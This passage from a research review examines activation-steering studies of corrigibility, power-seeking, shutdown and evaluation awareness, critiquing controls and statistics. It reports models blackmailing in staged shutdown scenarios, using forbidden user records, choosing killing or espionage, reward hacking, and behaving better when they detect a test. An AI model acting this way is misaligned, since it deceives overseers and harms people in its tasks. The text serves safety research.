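so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same holds for v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. A steering vector is non-identifiable if behaviour cannot determine which of these vectors is the right one.

The argument is valid, but nothing guarantees that a real model has a suitable v₀. J changes from prompt to prompt, and the same v₀ would have to work for all of them. J also has many more rows (one per token in the vocabulary) than columns (one per entry of the activation), so there may be no direction that it maps exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably in only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. But the output can still depend on a direction in which activations barely vary, as the dormant unit in the three-unit network illustrates. Venkatesh and Kurapath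 acknowledge that they do not prove a connection between low variation and lack of effect on the output.

Its experiments cover formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector hardly changed how strongly classifiers detected the trait in the output. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. The paper also compares a difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Their effects on the classifier scores still differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Two vectors that both did very little would also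 produce similar scores, so the similarity is informative only where each vector clearly changes the trait.

The vectors had similar effects on a coarse measure of the trait, but much less similar effects on the model's raw outputs. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. If the model ignored the added vector, the shift would be zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the shift was smaller than the one caused by replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so replacing one with the other changes the activation about √2 times as much as adding a perpendicular vector does. One would therefore expect a ratio near 0.71 without any special equivalence, and all five ratios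 for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

It is a problem for claims about traits even if different vectors have similar effects only on a coarse measure, because the evidence for a corrigibility vector consists of such measures. Braun's thesis compares seven ways of writing the training prompts for CAA, with or without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer letter. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar and no format was consistently best. Mostly the same question sets were easy to steer whichever format was used. The effects on individual questions were much less consistent across formats, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated.

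Two teams could therefore publish corrigibility vectors that have the same average effect but point in different directions and succeed on different questions. Both vectors could be useful for control, but the average effect alone would not show that either team had found the direction in which the model represents corrigibility.

### Other explanations for the shift toward consent

The vector does change Llama 2's stated answers. The change appears on held-out questions and in written answers, and it reverses when the multiplier is negative. Tan and colleagues also found the corrigibility set highly steerable in separate experiments. These results make the vector a control handle by the standards set out at the start. To support a claim about a disposition, the evidence would also have to rule out other explanations for the same results.

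One possible explanation is that the vector increases agreement in general. In the examples that Panickssery and colleagues print for corrigibility and survival instinct, the model is asked to consent to or authorise something, so the answer that accepts human control is also the agreeable one. Tan and colleagues found that, in question sets with "Yes" and "No" answers, models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes". Rewording half of the items so that "No" is the answer that accepts human control would help distinguish corrigibility from agreement. If the question is "Do you object to this change?", a corrigibility vector should make "No" more likely, while an agreement vector should make "Yes" more likely.

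Alternatively, the vector may reflect how text depicts an AI that consents, regardless of what this model tends to do. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2, before it was trained as an assistant, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The direction therefore seems to exist before chat training, though that training could still have made the assistant rely on it. To test this, researchers could ablate the direction and check whether the unsteered model becomes less willing to accept changes.

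The questions also involve little conflict. Using more slang, for example, wouldn't interfere with any task the model is trying to finish, so it has no reason to resist. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred somewhat less well to prompts where the unsteered model behaved differently than it did on the training prompts. A model that resists correction in order to finish a task would be behaving differently in this way, so a vector made from low-stakes questions may be least reliable there.

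## What corrigibility and power-seeking vectors change besides their target

Two studies from mid-2026 found that corrigibility, survival-instinct and power-seeking vectors also change a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a vector isolated corrigibility, adding it would not change unrelated behaviour like this.

### Refusal of harmful requests

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, made corrigibility and power-seeking vectors with the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues. They gave the steered models harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, both as written and combined with each of six jailbreaks. An automated judge counted the unsafe answers. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers without steering and the change in percentage points after adding each vector once.

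| Model | No steering, average | Corrigibility, plain requests | Corrigibility, average | Power-seeking, plain requests | Power-seeking, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | +1.0 | +12.3 | −0.2 | +8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | +1.7 | +19.6 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | +16.1 | +21.3 | +0.5 | +1.7 |

The corrigibility questions are about changes that would make the model more helpful, honest and harmless. The vector therefore made the models more willing to be changed to be more harmless, while also making them more willing to help with harm.

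Adding either the corrigibility vector or the power-seeking vector raised the average in all three models, even though seeking power seems opposed to accepting human control. In Llama, subtracting the power-seeking vector raised the average by 6.6 points, more than adding it did, so steering Llama away from power-seeking made it less safe by this measure.

The side effect was also not proportional to the intended effect. In Llama, the power-seeking vector raised the probability of power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions from 32% to 72% but raised harmful compliance by only 1.7 points. The corrigibility vector raised the probability of corrigible answers from 89% to 98% and raised harmful compliance by 21.3 points.

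Weaker refusal under a corrigibility vector is poor evidence of anything specific to corrigibility, even though a model that defers to people could also be more obedient to users with harmful requests. Conciseness has no obvious connection to deference, yet a vector for it raised average harmful compliance in Qwen 7B by 8.0 points, nearly as much as the power-seeking vector. Its effect ranged from +26.1 points with one jailbreak to −20.9 with another. A sycophancy vector raised the average by 10.6 points while barely changing the model's sycophancy score (+0.05 on a ten-point scale).

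*OPIUM* reports a larger effect on plain requests. Its corrigibility vector raised Qwen 7B's harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%, whereas Li and Kasneci found a baseline of 2.4% and a rise of 1.0 point for the same model. The studies used different requests and made their vectors separately. *OPIUM* also counts every non-refusal as compliance, while Li and Kasneci used a judge designed to discount empty answers. If steering mostly replaced refusals with vague replies, *OPIUM*'s measure would rise much more than theirs. Such results are hard to interpret without the baseline, the requests and the judge's rule.

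### Overlap with the refusal direction

The proposed explanation is that the vectors overlap with the direction that Arditi and colleagues used to control refusal. Suppose this refusal direction is r = (0, 1) and a corrigibility vector is v = (4, −3). Adding v also shifts the activation by −3 along r, toward compliance. The cosine similarity between v and r is −3/5 = −0.6.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this idea with nine vectors, including corrigibility and survival instinct, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. If A(m) is the share of harmful requests that succeed at multiplier m, the effect of a vector is

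slope = [A(1.5) − A(−1.5)] / 3

With one type of jailbreak, the correlation between this slope and the cosine similarity was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B, it was 0.15, although the correlation was strongly negative for plain requests and for a second jailbreak.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the team replaced v with v − (v·r)r, which turns (4, −3) into (4, 0). This reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. The component along r therefore accounts for a small part of the effect, even though the overlap predicts the effect well. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the removed component. Vectors with a similar overlap may also share something else, such as a tendency to agree, that weakens refusal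 in another way.

Fewer harmful answers can also be a sign that a model refuses too much. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed along the refusal direction and made models comply with fewer harmful requests, but it also made Qwen models refuse far more harmless ones.

### Separating the two effects

Li and Kasneci looked for a better direction to remove. They trained a unit vector b for each steering vector v and used

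v* = v − (b·v)b,

rescaled to the length of v. Training adjusted b so that the steered model would refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. Two constraints limited how far the steered outputs could move from those under v, and how much refusal of harmless requests could rise. The table shows average harmful compliance for the corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness vectors together.

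| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept most of their effect on the traits when GPT-4o scored written answers. On average, they produced 105% of the original shift in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. *OPIUM* reached a similar result with a different method. It trained a vector to reproduce the steered model's later activations on 32 harmless prompts and the unsteered model's on 32 harmful ones. Harmful compliance fell below the baseline, though the study measured the traits only with multiple-choice questions.

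A model can give more corrigible answers without becoming more willing to help with harm, so two vectors can have similar trait scores but very different effects on safety.

The corrected vector also affects more than corrigibility. In Qwen 7B, adding it lowered average harmful compliance by 10.4 points, and subtracting it lowered compliance by 15.3 points. A vector unrelated to refusal would leave compliance unchanged, and one with a linear effect would lower it in one direction and raise it in the other. The vector's training may have contributed, since the objective rewards refusal above the baseline. Alternatively, any disturbance of this size might make some jailbreaks fail. Steering with random vectors of the same length could test this.

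The separation also depended on the constraints. For corrigibility in Llama, the corrected vector raised the trait score by 1.75 points out of 10. Without the constraint on the steering effect, the score fell by 1.34 points. Without either constraint, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points, and the score fell by 4.15 points because the model declined to answer most questions. A corrigibility score can therefore drop when a model refuses more, even if its attitude to correction has not changed.

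The directions learned for different vectors had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so they partly overlap. Li and Kasneci removed the average of three learned directions from the sycophancy vector, which reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7. A correction made for one vector helps with another, but each vector's side effects still need to be measured.

### Power-seeking vectors and the claim of a primitive drive

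In an earlier experiment on power-seeking, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023, *Representation Engineering*) computed directions for power from scenarios ranked by how much power they involved. To change behaviour, they used low-rank adapters (small trained additions to a model's weights) instead of adding a vector. The adapters targeted both immorality and power-seeking, so the results do not show the effect of targeting power-seeking alone.

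They tested Llama 2 Chat on 30 games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures that Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*. The benchmark's power score adds up the influence of an agent's in-game choices on physical energy, money, well-being and social status, as *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains.

| Model | Adapter | Power score | Game points |
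|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toward power | 108.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 106.2 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Away from power | 100.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | Toward power | 105.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 105.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Away from power | 99.9 | 18.8 |

Steering away from power lowered the score by 5–6% without reducing game points. Steering toward it had almost no effect in the larger model, while in the smaller one the score rose slightly and play got worse. The effect is modest, but the game points make it possible to check whether a model acquired less power only because it played badly.

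*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, punctuation habits and imitations of famous people. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. Power-seeking was among the behaviours where steering outperformed simply prompting for the behaviour by the most. Bas and Novak infer that misaligned behaviours "appear to be 'primitive' drives in the model's optimization landscape".

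A drive should affect what a model does without steering, which the experiment did not measure. Steering also worked well for double spacing, which is not a drive. The comparison with prompting may also have favoured misaligned behaviours. Llama averaged 69.4 when prompted to show them and 88.7 when prompted to adopt personas such as pirates, perhaps because safety training makes models resist prompts for misaligned behaviour. The lower score left more room for improvement, but steering raised it only to 71.3.

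Bas and Novak also argue that highly steerable behaviours have distinct representations. Their data give this little support, because the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.05). Across all behaviours, steered answers were also less coherent than prompted ones (49.3 compared with about 88) and less relevant to the question (44.0 compared with around 80). Bas and Novak acknowledge that the judge may have given high scores to caricatured answers.

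Testing for a drive to seek power would require measuring how often the unsteered model acquires resources or influence in tasks that do not call for it, and checking whether ablating the power-seeking direction reduces this behavior without harming performance.

### Prompts that suppress instrumental strategies

Prompts can produce similar shifts without directly editing the activations. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, studied strategies that would help an agent achieve almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or evading monitoring. Each of 76 scenarios included one of two short texts, which either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides. A judge model then labelled the written answers.

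Qwen3 30B Instruct proposed or endorsed such strategies in 81.69% of answers with the first text and 2.82% with the second. Refusals rose from 12.68% to 19.72%, so they can account for only about 7 points of the 79-point drop. The comparison has no neutral text, so it can't show how much the first text encouraged these strategies and how much the second suppressed them. Hoscilowicz explicitly treats the categories as labels for outputs and does not infer drives or intentions from them.

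The result suggests an alternative explanation for steering. If one paragraph of instructions can change so many answers, a vector with a similar effect may be making the model behave as if it had received such instructions. The experiment scored only text, so it does not show whether a model with real tools would change its actions as much.

### Shutdown responses in a small Qwen model

In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to change a model's answers about shutdown while leaving its other answers alone. The model chose between STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left a process running. The process was the model itself in some scenarios and a different one in others. The experiment compared the probabilities of the two answer letters, and nothing was running that the model could stop or protect.

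Davaripour computed the gradient of the KEEP score minus the STOP score with respect to the activation at layer 10, then averaged the gradients over 24 scenarios. The resulting direction, v, points toward a stronger preference for KEEP.

The procedure had several steps:

1. A classifier decided whether the prompt was about shutdown. If not, the model answered without steering.
2. If the model already preferred STOP, the procedure kept that answer.
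3. Otherwise, it subtracted v at up to five strengths, starting with the weakest.
4. It accepted the first strength that changed KEEP to STOP, provided the two valid answer letters together kept at least half of the probability and lost no more than 0.02 of it.

The classifier recognised 72 of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios. Each scenario appeared with both answer orders, and the model initially preferred KEEP in 84 of the resulting prompts. The procedure changed the model's preference to STOP in two of those 84 (2.4%). In both cases the model had already preferred STOP with the answers in the other order, so steering resolved an inconsistency instead of overcoming a stable preference. Both scenarios concerned the model's own shutdown.

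None of the answers to the 192 control prompts on other topics changed. This shows that the whole procedure was selective, but not that the direction was. The classifier left 88 of the 96 control scenarios unsteered, and the procedure accepted a change only if the answer switched from KEEP to STOP, which were not possible answers in the control tasks. The study also didn't test random directions at the same five strengths. Because the steering direction succeeded only twice, even one success from a random direction would substantially weaken the evidence for it.

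### Compliance, capability and persona

The side effects suggest other explanations for a higher corrigibility score or a lower power-seeking score. One is a general tendency to agree, which could also explain the Llama 2 results. It fits Llama 3.1 too, where the corrigibility vector increased harmful compliance and reduced refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests by 5.6 percentage points. Such refusals hardly changed in Qwen 7B, but at 1.2% they were already too rare to fall by much.

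Measuring how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests would show whether a corrigibility vector also increases general compliance. So would testing a request that a compliant model would accept but a corrigible one would refuse, such as an unauthorised user's request to switch off a monitoring tool. A corrigibility vector should make the model refuse such requests more often.

A vector can also change answers by damaging the model's ability to understand the question. Li and Kasneci tested for this. At the strength used in the first table, the corrigibility vector lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81.9% to 75.1%, but changed its accuracy on two knowledge tests by less than a point. In Qwen 7B, mathematical accuracy did not change while harmful compliance rose by 12.3 points, so a general loss of capability is unlikely to explain the rise.

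A check for lost capability works only if the test can detect a loss. Li and colleagues report that steering barely affects general capability, citing MMLU, a test with four options per question. But Gemma 7B scored 22.0% with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly detect damage. Qwen 7B scored between 42.9% and 58.4% depending on the vector, against 46.1% without one. Since Li and Kasneci measured 73.0% for the same model without steering, much of this variation probably reflects the format of the answers. For claims about oversight, researchers should also ask the steered model who requested the shutdown and what will happen if it agrees, because its consent means little if it gets these answers wrong.

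A vector may instead change the model's tone or the character it plays. Zou and colleagues give an example in which raising "happiness" made Llama 2 Chat enthusiastic and willing to answer a harmful request it had refused. A judge that scores only written answers could mistake a submissive tone for corrigibility, or theatrical talk of domination for power-seeking.

Rewriting the answers in a neutral style before judging them would reduce the influence of tone. Scoring unrelated traits, such as cheerfulness and formality, would show whether the whole persona had shifted. The decisive measurement is how often the model uses a simulated tool that can delay its shutdown. If a vector makes the model write more favourably about being shut down but the model uses the tool just as often, the vector has changed how the model talks about shutdown without changing how it responds to it.

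## Evaluation-awareness vectors and unrelated control directions

A test with a simulated shutdown tool measures a model's disposition only if the model would act the same way with a real tool. Language models often detect that a scenario is artificial, an ability called evaluation awareness, and their reasoning or answers sometimes mention it. A model that behaves well only because it has detected a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

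Researchers can test whether a model misbehaves less because it recognises an evaluation by making a vector for being evaluated and subtracting it while the model takes a safety test. If misbehaviour increases, awareness of the test may have been holding it back. But the vector may also contain something else, or any disturbance of that size might have the same effect, so the conclusion depends heavily on the control vectors.

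### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes an early attempt. The researchers used steering to suppress sparse autoencoder features that became more active over the course of training on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* names two of these features, "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that the researchers also used contrasts between prompts that introduce a scenario as fiction and prompts that introduce it as real.

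Anthropic measured the effect with automated audits, in which another AI model sets up scenarios and looks for misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 tended to show more concerning behaviour in settings where it less often mentioned being tested, although the trend was noisy. In every setting, it showed no more of this behaviour than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. A single internal representation may both prompt the model to mention the test and restrain it, or writing that it is being tested may itself restrain the model.

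In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and found 4.1 million user records marked "do not use". It normally left them out, citing consent and legal risk. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used them while writing that this violated the policy. In the normal refusal, as printed, the model does not mention a test. The feature may respond to signs of wrongdoing as well as signs that a scenario is staged, so suppressing it could make the model less wary of both.

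Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, which is closer to the evidence that a claim about a disposition needs. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final one mentioned the test so often that too few other answers were left to study. They collected ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misaligned behaviour only weakly, and even more weakly when the researchers measured it on the prompt alone.

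In that prompt-only analysis, all ten answers to a prompt share the same feature values, so the comparison is between 100 prompts rather than 1,000 independent cases. A more outlandish prompt may both look more staged and describe a more obvious wrong, which could produce the correlation even if evaluation awareness had no influence. Anthropic points out that even if evaluation awareness does have some influence, the model need not be deceiving anyone, since recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

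### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment with four contrastive vectors:

- an average over varied system prompts that indicate a test or real use, which came from Hua and colleagues
- the same contrast, recorded at the end of a generic user message that followed the system prompt
- an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" against one having a conversation with a user
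- a fictional scenario against a real one.

The researchers used what they call random vectors as controls, deriving them from pairs of sentences with similar structure and irrelevant content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of the middle layer's activations, and subtracted them at a strength of 0.1, roughly the strongest setting that kept garbled or otherwise unusual output negligible.

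| Test | Result of subtracting the evaluation vectors |
|---|---|
| Automated audits | The testing-against-conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. |
| Blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime | Rates stayed near zero with every vector. |
| Helping to deceive a user, and sycophancy | Scores stayed near zero with every vector. |
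| Biology questions | Accuracy did not change significantly. |

With the testing-against-conversation vector subtracted, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often in the audits than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic considers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would reason this way with real users too.

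Another possible explanation is that subtracting this vector makes the model more eager to serve whoever is asking, since it moves the model away from "testing" and toward "having a conversation with a user". That would raise the same two scores. The train vectors make it less likely that an arbitrary sentence pair would have produced the effect, but they don't show which part of this pair did. Since the other three evaluation vectors had much smaller effects, being evaluated may not be the part that matters.

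The near-zero blackmail rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of blackmail would raise a 50% blackmail rate to 73%, but a 1% rate to only 2.7%. A small experiment could easily miss the smaller increase.

Steering may not have removed the awareness either. Anthropic applied an activation oracle, a model that describes in words what another model's activations contain, to 50 random tokens from each blackmail run. Subtracting the testing-against-conversation vector nearly eliminated written mentions of a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of runs. A run counted as aware if the oracle's description of at least one token suggested awareness. If the oracle made that mistake on 2% of tokens, independently, 64% of runs without awareness would be counted as aware, so some of the runs still counted after steering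 could be errors.

Results also differ between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness in open reasoning models changed their compliance with harmful requests by different amounts and in different directions. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

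### A vector about bookshelves in GLM-5

In 2026 the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the Opus 4.6 procedure on the open-weight model GLM-5. The team used the blackmail scenario, a kind of test that other researchers have used for emotion vectors. It steered GLM-5 at all layers at once and ran mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the model still worked.

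The team also tried vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs. One pair contrasted placing a book on the top shelf with placing it on the bottom shelf, and its vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it never did and often stated that it was in a test.

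An increase in blackmail after subtracting an evaluation vector is not enough to show that evaluation awareness had been preventing it, because a vector about bookshelves can produce a similar increase. But the bookshelf vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test, so it may have affected blackmail by changing evaluation awareness. If so, it was a poor control, and the awareness hypothesis could still be right. The team thinks the original experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

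The team also found that one vector could make the model mention tests less often and make blackmail rarer among the runs that did not mention one. Suppose a model never blackmails when it mentions a test. If a is the share of runs that mention one and b is the blackmail rate in the rest, then

overall blackmail rate = (1 − a) × b

If a model never blackmails in runs where it mentions a test, its overall blackmail rate depends on the share of runs that mention a test (a) and the blackmail rate in the other runs (b). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the overall rate is 10%. If steering lowers a to 0.2 and b to 0.25, the overall rate doubles to 20%, even though b has halved. The vector may have made the model less inclined to blackmail. Alternatively, the runs that stopped mentioning a test may still involve awareness of it, which would lower b without changing that inclination. The overall rate cannot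 distinguish these explanations, so researchers should report a and b separately.

After the replication, researchers cannot assume that unrelated vectors will have small effects, and have to measure those effects in each model and scenario. The replication does not overturn the audit results for Opus 4.6, where the train vectors had much smaller effects than the testing-against-conversation vector. The team also tried vectors that change what the model believes the test is for, such as measuring safety or capability, instead of whether it believes it is being tested. In early results, these worked at least as well.

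### Random directions and unrelated meanings

A random control vector would have tested something different from the train and shelf vectors. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of about 10/√5000 = 0.14 along any given direction. A vector of the same length made from two sentences might have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction that affects blackmail, so its component along that direction would be 2, about 14 times as large. Later layers are also more likely to respond to a vector made from a sentence pair, because such differences occur when the model reads text.

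If an evaluation vector has a larger effect than random vectors of the same size, the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. If it also has a larger effect than vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, a meaningful change of content alone does not explain it either. To support a claim about evaluation awareness in particular, the controls should include vectors for the other concepts suspected of causing the effect. For Opus 4.6, one such control could contrast an assistant eager to please its user with an indifferent one, without mentioning tests.

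The sign of an effect is also informative. Let f(α) be the blackmail rate at strength α. It can change in two ways:

reversible part = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

one-way part = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

Suppose the blackmail rate is 40% without steering. If steering damages the model so much that it can't carry out the blackmail, the rate might fall to 10% in both directions, which gives a reversible part of 0 and a one-way part of −30 points. If the rate is instead 70% in one direction and 10% in the other, the reversible part is 30 points and the one-way part is 0. The shelf vector's opposite effects resemble the second case, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The vector apparently overlaps with something that influences blackmail, although the sentences used to build it have nothing to do with blackmail or tests.

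Reversible effects also make the average effect of several controls misleading. If four control vectors change the rate by +30, −30, +25 and −25 points, their average effect is zero even though each effect is large. Researchers should compare the evaluation vector's effect with the spread of the control effects. Even if the evaluation vector were no different in kind from 19 control vectors, it would have the largest effect of the 20 one time in 20, so a few controls cannot provide strong evidence.

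Researchers can also compare the effects of steering with those of prompt changes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness in several open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was. Removing instructions that asked a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. If a prompt change and a steering vector both reduce awareness and change behaviour in the same way, the behaviour change is less likely to be a side effect of the vector.

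### Models with a known response to tests

Nobody knows how Claude or GLM-5 would behave if it were unaware of the test, so steering results on these models can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues solved this problem by training a model to behave differently in tests. They began by training it further on documents stating that it uses Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. They found that steering could suppress evaluation awareness and make the model act as if it were deployed.

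Type hints have no moral content, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that only made the model less ethical or more obliging would remove them. But a vector could also remove them by changing the model's coding style. To rule this out, researchers could train a second model with the opposite habit, using type hints in deployment and omitting them in tests. A vector that suppresses evaluation awareness should remove the hints from the first model's test answers and add them to the second model's.

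A known response also helps researchers choose the steering strength. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that adds a marker to its answers when it treats the input as an evaluation. Without steering, the marker appeared in 98.2% of answers to reasoning-benchmark questions, but in only 4.4% of answers to prompts from real user conversations. For each direction, the study tried 11 sets of layers at three strengths and kept the setting that changed the marker rate most while benchmark accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of its original 74.8%. The best of 33 settings may look effective by chance, so researchers should also try 33 settings for a control direction.

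In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering to switch off known backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a specific trigger) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such behaviour with probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, while a direction made from the trigger itself worked better. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

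Success in such a model shows that the method can work, but awareness that researchers train into a model may be simpler than awareness that arises on its own. A vector that completely removes type hints might remove only part of what GLM-5 uses to recognise a staged blackmail scenario.

### Splitting an "automated grading" vector

Another way to find out what a vector does is to separate its parts and steer with each. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a September 2026 post about Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, provided a vector that could be separated this way. The vector is the average difference over 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt states that a script will check the answer, and the other states that a person will evaluate it. The team added the vector at layer 36.

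Steering toward the script made the model more willing to kill and commit corporate espionage in staged scenarios, and more inclined to seek power in the MACHIAVELLI games. Steering toward the person had the opposite effects. However, steering toward the script also reduced deception in the games and made blackmail slightly rarer. On ImpossibleBench, steering toward the person increased cheating, contrary to the team's expectations.

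The team interprets the results as a shift in persona, because an automated grader would have no reason to reward killing, but it is unsure. Readers proposed instead that Qwen may associate the word "human" with good conduct, or that a script may suggest a game without real stakes.

The team's follow-up tests provide evidence against the first suggestion. The team made one vector by comparing prompts about a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader, and made another the same way for an automated grader. Steering away from the human-grader direction did not increase misalignment in the staged scenarios. The two new vectors have similar lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, probably because both represent the presence of a grader. Subtracting one from the other cancels this shared part and leaves the original vector. If the lengths are equal, the original vector has a cosine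 similarity of only about 0.32 with the human-grader vector, so it is not surprising that the two behave differently.

A commenter on the post noticed that the prompts changed two things at once. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person judged how good it was. The commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine (M) or human (H) with correctness (C) or quality (Q), and computed

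evaluator direction = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion direction = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The two add up to MC − HQ, the original contrast. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the criterion direction and 0.66 with the evaluator direction, but only 0.27 with a contrast between a benchmark and real work. Its similarity with a contrast between ruthless and ethical conduct was 0.02. A researcher who looked only at these similarities would therefore not have expected the vector to make the model more willing to kill.

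The commenter then removed each component's overlap with the other and steered with both, along with a random vector of the same length as the original. In each table cell, the left number is for steering toward the person or quality, and the right number is for steering toward the script or correctness. For the random vector, the numbers are for steering in its two opposite directions. The last column measures how far the model pursues the stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

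| Vector, at strength 0.1 | Killing | Leaking secrets | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 13 / 23 |
| Evaluator only | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 12 / 23 |
| Criterion only | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 18 / 17 |

At this strength, harmful actions changed with the criterion component and reward hacking changed with the evaluator component, so a single vector had at least two separate effects. The evidence for reward hacking is more robust. At strength 0.3, the evaluator component moved the gap from 8 to 30, while the random vector moved it only from 17 to 14.

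The results from the staged scenarios are less reliable. All their rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per cell, so a difference of 0.2 is only about two standard errors. At strength 0.3, the evaluator component also changed the rate of killing from 0.32 to 0.74. The rate of leaking was 0.94 with the random vector applied in one direction and 0.48 in the other. A random vector can therefore also have large, opposite effects in such scenarios, and the experiment used only one. The commenter described the work as rushed and considers the scenario results robust only at the lower strength.

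The commenter also scored personality traits in written answers from 0 to 100. At strength 0.3 toward the script, the original vector raised power-seeking from 19 to 33, and the evaluator component alone raised it to 42. The criterion component lowered it to 13, although it was the component that had increased killing and leaking at the lower strength. None of the vectors changed the score for resisting shutdown.

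## Emotion vectors and blackmail in a shutdown scenario

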